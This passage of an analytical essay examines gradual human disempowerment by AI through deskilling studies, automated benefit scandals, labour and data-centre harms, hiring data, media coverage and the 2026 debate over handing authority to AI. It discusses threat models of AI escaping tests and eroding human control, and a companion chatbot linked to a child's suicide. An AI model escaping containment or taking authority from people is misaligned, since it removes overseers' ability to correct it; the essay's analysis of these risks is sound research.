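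The study's definition of disempowerment leaves out some of what concerns Pettit. A user who obeyed excellent advice on every subject would not count as disempowered, even if one company controlled the adviser and the user could no longer manage without that adviser.

### Doctors working without their AI

Losing a skill doesn't always mean losing control. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have satellite navigation. The loss matters more if people sometimes have to work without the technology, or want the option of giving it up.

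Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot adenomas in late 2021. The centres used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided work before and after its introduction. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations before (28.4%) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

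The study compared two periods and did not randomise exposure to AI. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The odds of finding an adenoma fell by 27% in the raw figures and by 31% after adjustment, so the recorded differences between patients don't explain the fall, though unrecorded ones might. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, mentions seasonal variation as another possible explanation. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the Polish team did not report how long doctors spent withdrawing the instrument, which can affect how much they find. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

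*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports on 5,013 colonoscopies by 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after a period of using AI. Experienced doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across in 28.3% of examinations before they used AI and in 27.2% after they stopped. Less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after they stopped using it, their results did not differ significantly from those before AI.

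The results of the two studies, both of which Mori worked on, may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using AI. But their margin of error for experienced doctors allows for anything between a fall to about 23% and a rise to about 31%, so they can't rule out a moderate lasting loss. AI might also help beginners learn. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, reported that trainees who had learned with AI did better work later, but assessed only six doctors.

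Loss of skill could also make AI look more useful than it is. Budzyń and colleagues cite an analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If the unaided doctors in those trials had got worse through using AI on other days, the comparison would exaggerate the benefit. In the extreme case where all of them had declined as much as the Polish doctors, the gain over doctors who had never used AI would be

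8.1 − 6.0 = 2.1 percentage points

Zhou cautions that nobody can support this explanation without checking whether the unaided doctors in each trial had used AI.

### If people prefer the exchange

People who understand that convenience can reduce their power may still choose it. Competent adults usually know better than outsiders what is good for them, so if they understand the exchange and prefer it, it is hard to see who has harmed them. People can also delegate a task without giving up the right to take it back, just as a family that hires an accountant still owns its money. Anthropic notes that the users in its study asked for scripts and verdicts rather than being passively manipulated, with "people voluntarily ceding" their agency. Stopping them to protect their freedom would also take a choice away from them.

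This objection holds in many ordinary cases, but it depends on people being able to change their minds. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society should let adults make almost any choice that doesn't harm others. He made an exception for selling oneself into slavery, because that choice gives up all later ones. Using AI is nothing like a slavery contract, but a town may find it very hard to take back its planning department if the last human planner retired twenty years ago. The Norwegian doctors could return to unaided work after months with AI partly because they had trained without it. People born after a handover, like Vashti, never agreed to it.

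Individual choices can also add up to something that nobody chose. Suppose a million people can each gain £1,000 a year by letting AI replace their work. Each replacement weakens everyone's collective influence slightly, at a cost to each person of half a penny a year. Then

if one person accepts, that person gains £1,000 − £0.005 = £999.995

if everyone accepts, each person gains £1,000 − (1,000,000 × £0.005) = −£4,000

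A fully informed person would still accept, because refusing alone would give up £1,000 to save half a penny. So universal acceptance doesn't show that people prefer the result. The example assumes that collective influence is worth at least £5,000 a year to each person. If losing it cost them only £500, they would all be better off with the exchange. They could vote on a common rule about whether to accept, but only while their votes still affected the outcome.

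Finally, the extra welfare may last only as long as the people in control want it to. In the imaginary town, average income has doubled from 100 to 200. Suppose there is a 3% chance each year that those who control the AI permanently cut it to 20. The average income that residents can expect after *t* years is

20 + 180 × 0.97ᵗ

This falls to about 153 after ten years and drops below the original 100 after 27 years. If the yearly chance of a cut were only 0.3%, it would stay above 100 for about 270 years. The comparison is a little unfair to the exchange because it treats the old income as secure, which wages never are.

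The calculation gives residents a reason to care about power even if they value only their welfare. The less reliable their protectors are, the stronger that reason is. Pettit's objection would remain even if there were no chance of a cut, because residents would still live at someone else's mercy. Someone who doesn't share that concern could reasonably accept the exchange if the income were firmly guaranteed, but residents who had lost their influence would need somebody else to enforce the guarantee.

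## Who meets the gradual harms of AI first

The residents of the imaginary town lost their influence together, but in real populations some people meet a new technology before others. Writers on automation and AI point to several groups harmed early, including benefit claimants, data workers, people who live near data centres and young people looking for office jobs. The harm to some of these groups is well documented, but it doesn't always involve a loss of influence, and AI isn't always the cause.

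### Debts calculated by computer

The clearest evidence comes from government systems much simpler than modern AI. In 2015 Australia's government began testing a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid benefits. Claimants reported their earnings every fortnight, but the software divided each person's annual income from tax records by 26 and treated the result as their earnings in every fortnight.

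This method fails when income is uneven. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in six months of work, then spends six months on a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned. The software spreads the wages over the whole year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, so

benefit due, according to the software = A$500 − (0.5 × A$1,000) = A$0

debt = 13 fortnights × A$500 = A$6,500

Under Robodebt, a person who owed nothing could be made to prove it, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Before that, staff would often have checked with the employer.

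Between 2015 and 2019 the government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. When one of them, Andie Fox, criticised the scheme in a newspaper in 2017, the department gave details of her case to another journalist. In March that year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that averaging did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish rulings at that level, so other claimants could not use the decision. The government conceded in November 2019, when it faced a test case in the Federal Court.

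In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. It could demand repayment of the whole benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, because of a missing signature. From 2013 the authority also used a risk model that learned from past cases, and not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's risk score. The model only chose applications for officials to check. The demands for full repayment came from a strict reading of the law, which the highest administrative court upheld until 2019.

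| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | About 433,000 | More than 40,000 parents |
| Government lawyers warn of a legal problem | 2014 | March 2017 |
| An outside body finds fault | Tribunal ruling, March 2017 | National Ombudsman's report, August 2017 |
| The government starts paying people back | July 2020 | December 2019 |

Both groups eventually got a hearing through courts, journalists and members of parliament, after the agencies' complaint procedures had failed them. As in the Post Office case, officials carried on after their own lawyers had raised doubts. Testimonial injustice probably played a larger part in the Netherlands, where nationality counted against people.

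These schemes illustrate part of the argument for gradual disempowerment. An official who phones an employer may realise that a debt makes no sense, and Robodebt removed most of those calls. But ministers and senior officials chose both policies and could have ended them at any time. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021, although the prime minister's party won the election two months later. Other people's misuse of power harmed the victims, who still had institutions that could correct it.

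### People whom software cannot read

Robodebt's victims were in trouble because a government computer held records about them. In *The Invisibility Hypothesis*, Lechuga López and Lara (2026) worry about people who have no such records. They describe people with a stable identity, traceable transactions, and work that software can measure and compare as *machine-legible*. A salaried accountant is machine-legible, but a street vendor who takes cash and keeps no books is not.

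One hypothesis is that as AI takes over decisions about credit, insurance, contracts and public programmes, it will favour people whose records it can check and exclude informal workers and small producers, many of them in Africa, Latin America and South Asia. For example, a lender's software might reject a vendor who has no sales records. Without a loan, the business would stay small and informal, so it would have no records for its next application either.

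On this account, exclusion can come long before automation. A fruit vendor can lose access to credit without being replaced by a robot. Lechuga López and Lara expect routine office workers to lose their jobs early because their work is already done on computers, while many physical jobs may last until cheap, reliable robots exist. They describe a change from exploitation to exclusion, since colonial powers needed the people they exploited, but an automated economy might function without the vendor's work.

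Lechuga López and Lara do not test this prediction. Banks were turning away people without paperwork long before AI, so researchers would have to show that automated decisions make the exclusion worse. They could compare loans to informal and salaried workers before and after lenders automate their decisions. Automation could also reduce the exclusion, since lenders in Kenya have used mobile phone records to offer small loans to people with no credit history. Lechuga López and Lara also describe a best case in which AI gives people everywhere access to expert knowledge.

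Legibility doesn't guarantee fair treatment either. The Australian government had its claimants' tax records, but its software misread the records of anyone whose earnings varied during the year. The hypothesis would be more complete if it also covered people whose records software can read but misinterprets.

If the hypothesis is right, the people it describes will find it especially hard to complain. Someone who receives a false debt notice can show it to a lawyer or a journalist, but the vendor may never learn that a program ruled out the loan, and may not even have applied for it.

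### People who label the data

Some workers in poorer countries are highly visible to AI companies, whose contractors can time each task the workers do. Data labellers sort and describe text and images used to train AI systems. Content moderators remove violent or abusive posts from social media. The same outsourcing firms often employ both.

In January 2023 *Time* magazine reported on workers in Nairobi who labelled text for Sama, an outsourcing firm, so that OpenAI could build a filter for toxic material. Some passages described child sexual abuse, murder and torture in detail. The workers took home about $1.32 to $2 an hour, while OpenAI's contracts paid Sama $12.50 an hour. Sama said this rate also had to cover its other costs.

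Daniel Motaung, a moderator whom Sama dismissed after he tried to organise a union, sued the firm and Meta, Facebook's owner, in Kenya in 2022. About 185 other moderators sued the next year. In September 2024, the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's argument that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. Like the residents of St. James Parish, the moderators had spent about two years arguing over whether a court should hear them. American moderators had already secured a settlement in 2020, when Facebook agreed to pay $52 million over their claims of psychological injury.

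The pay and the content of the work are well documented, but the scale of the psychological harm is less certain. A Kenyan psychiatrist examined 144 of the moderators who were suing and found severe post-traumatic stress disorder in most of them. However, people who sue are more likely to be ill than those who don't, and the assessment was part of their case, so the rate among all moderators could be much lower.

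Data labellers' injuries are a slow harm, because distress can build up over thousands of posts and last long after the job ends. AI companies still need these workers, which gives the workers some bargaining power, at least if they can organise without losing their jobs, so their injuries are not an early stage of disempowerment. In Lechuga López and Lara's terms, the workers are suffering exploitation, and exclusion would come later, if AI learned to label its own data.

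### Living beside a data centre

Utz (2026), in *Environmental Slow AI*, applies Nixon's idea to the buildings that run AI. Users see a chat window but not the power stations, cooling systems and chip factories behind it, and the harm is far from the people who cause it. Utz proposes showing users the energy and water used by each request. This would help make the harm visible to users, though people who live next to a data centre already know it is there.

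Utz also reports that training the AI model GPT-4 took 6% of the water used in West Des Moines, Iowa, in one month. The original press reports give that share for Microsoft's cluster of data centres in the area, so training GPT-4 may have used less. The month was also in summer, when cooling needs the most water, and the figure doesn't show that anyone else went short of water.

The evidence of a burden is stronger in Memphis, Tennessee. In 2024 Elon Musk's company xAI opened a data centre called Colossus near Boxtown, a neighbourhood that freed slaves founded after the Civil War. The company ran gas turbines there without air permits, saying that temporary turbines did not need them. In spring 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center photographed 35 turbines from the air. Gas turbines release nitrogen oxides, which help form smog and can worsen asthma. In July 2025 the county health department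 issued a permit for 15 turbines.

Air tests the city commissioned that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants measured, but they did not include ozone, the main harmful gas in smog. The area already had a refinery, other heavy industry and high rates of asthma before xAI arrived. So although the turbines clearly added pollution, nobody could easily show which illnesses they caused.

The slow harm in Boxtown drew attention unusually quickly. A famous owner, a new building and aerial photographs gave journalists a story, which older factories nearby had seldom done. Residents also had experience, because in 2021 they had helped defeat an oil pipeline whose planners had called the route a "point of least resistance". But the health department issued its permit despite their objections.

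Higher electricity bills are a more widely shared complaint. The independent monitor of PJM, a power grid serving about 67 million people in the eastern United States, estimated that current and expected demand from data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of reserving enough generating capacity for 2025–26. If households paid all of it, that would come to about

$9.3 billion ÷ 67 million ≈ $140 a person

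Businesses pay a share too, so the cost to households is lower. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory have found that rising demand tended to lower average electricity prices across American states in recent years, because more customers shared the fixed costs of the grid. Data centres can therefore raise bills in one place and lower them in another, depending on the grid's spare capacity and who pays for new power lines.

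On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all of them. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Such measures are most likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong, so the results don't measure national opinion, but they do show that people near data centres can still change a decision. These residents have so far lost mainly clean air and money, and they seem to have more influence over data centres than most people have over AI. One risk is that companies will respond by building where residents are poorer or less organised, as the Summers memo once suggested for toxic waste.

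### Young people looking for office work

For young workers, the harm is closer to disempowerment but the cause is less certain. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, studied American payroll records covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They ranked occupations by how much of the work AI could do and divided them into five groups. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. The shortfall is

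1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

Young people's employment in jobs exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. A year earlier, the gap was 15%. Older workers showed no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample grew by about 6%.

Employers created the gap by hiring fewer young people for exposed jobs, not by dismissing more people. Young workers also left those jobs at a lower rate. This can hide a harm. Suppose an office employs 100 people, and each year ten leave and ten join. If only six leave and six join, the office still employs 100 people, but there are 40% fewer openings for newcomers. Nobody has been laid off, and the people who would have filled the other four jobs don't know they missed out.

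Research in France found a similar pattern. In *Generative AI*, a Banque de France article of October 2026, Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report that permanent hiring of young people has fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022. Fewer contracts have also ended, and total employment doesn't differ significantly between firms that use AI heavily and other firms. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29.

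Statistics Canada found less evidence of an effect. *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (Mehdi and Frenette, 2026) reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025, both in jobs where AI could do much of the work and in jobs where it could not. But the number of programmers under 30 stagnated while the number aged 30 to 49 grew. A later study by the agency also found little evidence that AI was to blame for a decline in youth hiring, according to MoneySense (*Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*).

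| | United States | France | Canada (January study) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main measure | Number of employees at a fixed set of firms | New permanent contracts and contract endings | Employment across the economy |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | Employment 19% short of keeping pace | Hiring fell more than in other jobs | No general decline, but young programmers stagnated |
| Total employment | No widespread losses | No clear difference at firms that use AI heavily | Generally grew |

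The findings conflict less than the headlines suggest. None of the three countries shows widespread job losses, and a study of total employment can easily miss a fall in hiring. The Bank of Canada looked at how easily unemployed people found work, and its result was closer to the American one. Since 2019, finding a job has become harder in occupations highly exposed to AI than in others, while people in both groups have lost or left jobs at about the same rates.

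The samples also differ. The American firms all used the same payroll company and stayed in business throughout. Large employers and exposed occupations make up a larger share of that sample than of the whole economy, and the gap is smaller in national surveys. Canada had its own disturbances, including rapid population changes and trade tensions with the United States, and Mehdi and Frenette say they can't separate these from any effect of AI. If hiring has fallen everywhere, as Signal49's *AI on the Horizon* reports for Canada, a general slowdown is a simpler explanation than AI.

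Differences in education may explain part of the American result. In the longer-running of two samples, employment of young workers fell by about 18 percentage points more in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts this gap to about 9 points, so a slump in graduate hiring unrelated to AI could explain half of it. But AI is especially good at the kind of written knowledge that universities teach, so the adjustment may also remove part of AI's real effect. Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026) links remote work to a 28% fall in junior hiring for French office jobs, but remote work explains less of the American gap than education does, since adjusting for it still leaves about 15 points.

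Other evidence suggests that AI is a cause. The American losses are concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment has held steady or grown where they mainly use it to help with their own work. There is good evidence that young people are finding it harder to enter exposed occupations in the United States and France, and moderate evidence that AI is partly responsible. Brynjolfsson and colleagues present their figures as descriptions, not as estimates of what AI caused.

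Young people were heard mainly because economists had access to payroll records. A graduate with fifty rejections can't tell whether the cause was AI, interest rates or a weak application, and would have trouble persuading a reporter. Monthly records can show a pattern that no single applicant could see.

This could be an early stage of disempowerment, because people's influence over employers depends partly on employers needing them. People who were never hired can't strike, and employees who keep their jobs have less reason to strike for them. The loss is still small and possibly temporary, since young people's employment in less exposed occupations grew. To count as disempowerment in Kulveit and colleagues' sense, it would have to spread to those occupations and weaken young people's influence over more than their careers.

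### Professionals who can make themselves heard

Nixon expected slow violence to fall first on poor people whom the press ignores. AI may partly reverse this order, because it can do some well-paid office work before it can clean a hotel room. Insee (2026), the French statistics office, finds signs of falling employment in computer programming in both France and the United States, although the industry is producing more value. The French treasury's economics department, DG Trésor, says the first redundancies linked to AI have come mainly in finance and IT, but warns that some employers use AI as an excuse for cuts they wanted to make anyway.

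Professionals have better ways to object than the people of Pabellón did. In 2023 about 11,500 American film and television writers went on strike for 148 days, partly over AI. The contract that ended the strike barred studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts and from requiring writers to use it. The writers acted while studios still needed them, and they knew how to make their case and whom to make it to.

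However, the reversal is only partial. The American payroll data show no comparable gap for experienced workers, who have the most savings and the best contacts. People trying to join them are losing ground. Many exposed jobs are also neither well paid nor prominent. Loupia (2026) reports in *Les femmes occupent 63 % des postes les plus exposés à l’IA* that women make up 49.5% of French employees but nearly 63% of the 4.5 million most exposed to AI. Accounting, administrative and secretarial staff top the list.

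If journalists and programmers lose work early, the public will probably hear about it sooner than it heard about Robodebt. Whether that attention helps anyone else depends on what the journalists and programmers ask for. For example, the writers' contract protects people who write scripts, but a studio can still use AI to replace its payroll clerks.

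## Whether gradual disempowerment by AI would go unnoticed

A studio that replaces its payroll clerks with AI will probably not make the news, and neither will a council that lets AI rank its planning applications. If people lost their influence through thousands of changes like these, they might not realise it in time to object. The argument runs as follows:

1. The public and governments respond mainly to events.
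2. Gradual disempowerment would proceed mostly without events.
3. People would adapt to each step or be content with it.
4. Nobody would be counting the loss.
5. Therefore people would notice the loss only when it was too late to reverse it.

Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion doesn't strictly follow, because people can foresee a harm before they observe it. Eleven years before anyone reported the ozone hole, chemists warned that CFCs would destroy ozone. The argument therefore also assumes that early warnings about AI would not persuade enough people to act.

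### What news about AI covers

Events seem to affect how worried people are about AI. In mid-September, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that concern about AI evading human control had intensified "in recent days", while the industry argued over calls for a coordinated slowdown. But the first premise is only a general tendency. American disaster relief reached a larger share of droughts than of earthquakes, although television largely ignored the droughts.

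*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined English-language online news from six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. An AI model found negative effects of AI in 12,385 articles and sorted them into seven categories. The category covering over-reliance on AI, unsafe use and loss of human agency was the least common, at 9.3% of articles. In the United States, 37.3% of articles mentioned socioeconomic or environmental harms and 31.1% mentioned deliberate misuse.

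This ranking is weak evidence that journalists overlooked the loss of influence. The model classified the last category less accurately than any other. It also put stories about inequality and the economy in the socioeconomic category, although losing work is one of the main ways people could lose influence. The sample excludes paywalled articles and ends two years before AI leaders began arguing in public about handing decisions to AI.

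A larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), covers 16,312 news articles from 27 countries. About 25% of them mentioned economic risks, while about 7% mentioned existential ones, such as human extinction. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, argues that fears of malicious superintelligence and killer robots have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks. The study's figures suggest the opposite for economic risks, but it is hard to tell for political ones. The study had a category for risks to "structure and power", the coverage most relevant to gradual disempowerment, but left it out of the results because the AI model identified such stories too unreliably.

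### What incident databases can record

Researchers and regulators also learn about harm from databases of AI incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) quotes the AI Incident Database's definition of an incident, which requires a harmful or nearly harmful "event". Another database, AIAAIC, requires the event to be "sudden". In *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) analysed 499 incidents from these two databases and warned that harms which accumulate without a single trigger, such as the loss of human creativity and critical thinking, are unlikely to appear in them.

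Other definitions are wider. The OECD's monitor accepts "an event, circumstance or series of events". AIAAIC records "issues" separately from incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) reports that the repository held 411 issues and 1,009 incidents in September 2024 and emphasises broad effects such as job displacement. A database can therefore record slow harm, but only if somebody reports it. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, points out that these databases rely on media coverage, so they miss whatever journalists miss and contain too many cases involving large English-speaking companies.

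A slow harm can enter such a database when it ends in a recognizable event. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen et al., 2026) examines 1,331 reported incidents involving children, including the suicide of a fourteen-year-old boy after a relationship of several months with a companion chatbot. The paper notes that such a relationship can end in harm without any single message crossing a safety limit, so checking messages one at a time could miss the danger. It classifies the case by its outcome, as a loss of life. A child who depended on a chatbot for years without such an outcome would be much less likely to appear in the records. Gradual disempowerment might never produce an event that leads people to examine the earlier steps.

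But the second premise is too strong for the early stages. Redundancies, strikes, scandals such as Robodebt and local votes on data centres are all events that journalists report. It becomes more plausible later, when fewer people have jobs to lose and a strike no longer inconveniences anyone.

### Whether dramatic incidents help

Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks emergencies make slower changes harder to consider. *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026) begins with "Black October", some people's name for a wave of security flaws that AI systems had found in the internet's basic software. Ball expects another urgent matter every month and thinks officials will make much of AI policy "amid this clamor". Similarly, a murder trial or the Olympics can push a foreign disaster off the evening news.

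Incidents could also draw attention to the gradual loss of human control, since someone who reads about an AI agent escaping from a test may start to wonder who is in charge elsewhere. But escapes and gradual loss need different remedies. After the Finnish algae blooms of 1997, the government set up a monitoring network to warn swimmers, but this did not remove any nutrients from the water. Better containment would keep AI agents inside a test, but it would not affect a ministry that willingly hands its decisions over to AI.

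A serious AI incident might distract people from their gradual loss of influence to AI, or it might make them think more broadly about AI. Researchers could find out which effect is stronger by counting articles before and after an incident. Coverage of AI escaping human control should rise either way, but coverage of gradual loss of influence should fall if distraction is the stronger effect and rise if it is not.

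### Fast changes and hidden losses

Suppose the share of a city's decisions that people make falls steadily from 100% to 20%, and residents compare the present with about five years earlier. By the lag rule, the change they perceive while the decline continues is

over 80 years: 1 point a year × 5 years = 5 points

over 10 years: 8 points a year × 5 years = 40 points

The faster change is eight times as large each year, which makes it easier to notice, and most adults would remember the old arrangements. The third premise is therefore weaker for AI than for global warming. But a faster change also leaves less time to respond. If residents took five years to notice and another five to agree on a response, the faster change would already be complete, compared with only an eighth of the slower one.

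The rule also assumes that people can perceive what is changing. They can easily see that AI is doing more work. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September 2026, and many programmers remember writing all their code by hand. But the figure doesn't show whether programmers have lost any influence, because they may still decide what to build and whether to use it. As in the imaginary town, people often discover how much influence they have only when they object to something.

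People could object less if they were content. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state run largely by AI might have less crime, less petty corruption and better public services. Some residents might knowingly accept less influence in return, while others would have no reason to test whether they could still change a decision.

### Indicators of human influence

The fourth premise is mostly true at present, but people could make it false by starting to measure disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues also suggest tracking how many major company decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how effectively democratic processes still influence outcomes. They acknowledge that there is often no outside standard for judging whether an institution serves people.

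| Proposed indicator | What a change might show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of national income | Companies depend less on workers | The money may go to other people, and the share may fall only late in the process |
| Share of major company decisions that AI makes | Managers are handing over control | A manager who signs whatever AI proposes still counts as the person deciding |
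| AI spending that nobody supervises | People are losing control of resources | One careless approval can make thousands of purchases look supervised |
| Share of popular culture that people create | People have less say over ideas | People may write less but still choose what spreads |
| Complexity of new laws | Citizens can no longer follow what the state does | Laws can become more complex without AI, and AI may help citizens read them |
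| How often public objections change policy | The state is less responsive | People may object less because they approve, or because they have given up |

An indicator can also measure the wrong kind of freedom. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) compares measures of which outcomes remain possible with *empowerment*, a measure of how much information a person's actions carry about what happens next. Suppose residents vote on whether to keep or close a library. If the council always follows the vote, the vote can carry one bit of information about the outcome, enough to settle a yes-or-no question. If an AI planner ignores the vote, the vote carries none. In either case the library could stay open or close, so a measure of possible outcomes would show no change.

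A single index of human influence would also hide how that influence is distributed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes influence on a scale from 0 to 1, but notes this limitation. If half the population rose from 0.6 to 0.9 and the other half fell from 0.6 to 0.3, the average would still be 0.6. Somebody has to decide whose influence counts and over which decisions, and researchers can't settle that by collecting more data.

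Some forecasts also rely on assumptions where measurements are missing. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) assumes in its model that institutions lose 8% of their capacity each year, so half would be gone in a little over eight years. The figure comes from research on knowledge lost during outsourcing and skills lost through reliance on AI, which is only indirect evidence of how quickly governments are losing capacity. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that even in armed forces, control could decline too subtly for anyone to detect before people had given up their authority. It suggests studying the same systems over time, but says researchers first need a clearer definition of disempowerment.

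### What Americans say about AI

Americans have noticed AI. In a late September survey of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC research centre, 64% thought AI was developing too fast, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*).

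Ortutay and Sanders report that fear of a catastrophe, in which powerful AI escapes human control and harms humanity, has also become more pressing.

None of this shows that people have noticed a loss of influence. Someone may want AI under human control because they fear rogue machines, and may think it is developing too fast because they fear job losses. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main worry was losing work to self-driving trucks. That could reduce his bargaining power, but worrying about it is different from believing he already has less say than he used to.

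Pollsters could ask people directly about their influence, for example by asking every year whether they think they could get an AI system's decision changed if most of their neighbours objected to it. The answers would need checking against what happened to real objections, because people often believe things are getting worse when they aren't.

### The dispute of November 2026

The strongest evidence against the argument that gradual disempowerment would go unnoticed is that AI leaders have publicly debated the loss of human influence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in July 2025 that people might come to rely on AI systems they couldn't understand, and that "even without a drop of malevolence from anyone", society could "veer off in a sort of strange direction" (The Washington Times, 2025).

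Handing authority to AI became a subject of public dispute in November 2026. Mills (2026) reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. She also cited an interview in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said of life-critical cases that "we really want to turn it over" to AI. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, arguing that people should drive less once machines are demonstrably safer. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society.

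Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He said AI should remain subject to democratic processes, and that Mills's report in Axios had confused letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task, such as designing a cancer drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of talking about human control without changing what they build. Axios stood by the report, which had included a statement from Anthropic that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover.

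Amodei's distinction is sound for a single task, but gradual disempowerment could happen through many tasks. Suppose a city lets AI inspect its buildings, then assign its public housing, and later draft its budget. Each task has a beginning and an end, but after enough of them, the councillors may be approving plans that they can't check or replace. People debating whether to hand society over to AI could easily miss this, because nobody would ever propose the handover as a whole.

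The dispute was also unusually newsworthy because it involved famous people and startling quotations. It shows that journalists will report a loss of influence when powerful people disagree about it, but they may be less interested when a housing department stops overruling its software.

The claim that gradual disempowerment would go unnoticed is too strong, because many people have noticed AI and want it kept under human control, and some insiders and writers are discussing the loss of influence itself. More plausibly, people would know about the general danger but misjudge how much influence they had already lost.

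### Methods that worked for other slow harms

Scenarios can give a gradual loss the dates and characters it lacks. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes the better future that AI might bring, then asks readers to imagine a bad outcome a few years ahead. Forster did something similar in *The Machine Stops*. A dramatic ending, like that of *The Day After Tomorrow*, risks teaching people to look for the wrong thing. A scenario about gradual disempowerment would need to show shops and elections working normally while a character tries and fails to get a decision changed, which is harder to make exciting than a collapse.

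Thresholds set in advance transfer better, because a written limit does not move with people's expectations. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would be "evolving", and developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. In a commentary with the same title, Downes (2026) objects that this amounts to no limits.

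Downes's objection is too hasty, since a limit can change and still delay a developer who fails to meet its conditions. But a changing limit could also drift, as a baseline can. OpenAI also suggests measuring progress by *perplexity*, or how well a model predicts text. This measures what AI can do rather than how much say people have. For example, a fairly weak model could still take over a benefits office.

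A threshold for human influence would have to apply to the institutions that use AI. A city could require its benefits office to work without AI for one week a year, and halt further automation if the staff could no longer manage. This would cost money, and claimants might wait longer that week, but the test would reveal any loss of skill while people who remembered the work could still train others. Nobody yet knows at what point influence becomes hard to recover, and Kulveit and colleagues list this among the questions for research.

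Legal reporting duties could supply information that companies now keep to themselves. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) explains that public databases contain only what people have published or volunteered, whereas the European Union's AI Act requires developers of AI with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents. A draft code of practice also asked them to trace the events that led to each incident and analyse its causes. These duties would help after an accident, but they apply only once an incident has occurred. To reveal a gradual loss, an institution would need to publish regular figures, such as how many decisions AI made, how many people appealed, and how often a person changed the result.

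Lawsuits are less promising. Someone wrongly denied a loan by software may have a case, but a citizen whose vote matters a little less each year has no distinct injury to show a court.

### Noticed but not stopped

People can notice a loss and still think they have to accept it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes someone at a large AI company who expected AI to rule over people permanently. "It's not my preferred outcome," he said, but he thought nobody could now prevent superintelligence. Dean Ball, an OpenAI executive, told an audience at Harvard that people in the industry share this expectation because it seems inevitable to them, not because they agree it is good, as The Harvard Crimson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*.

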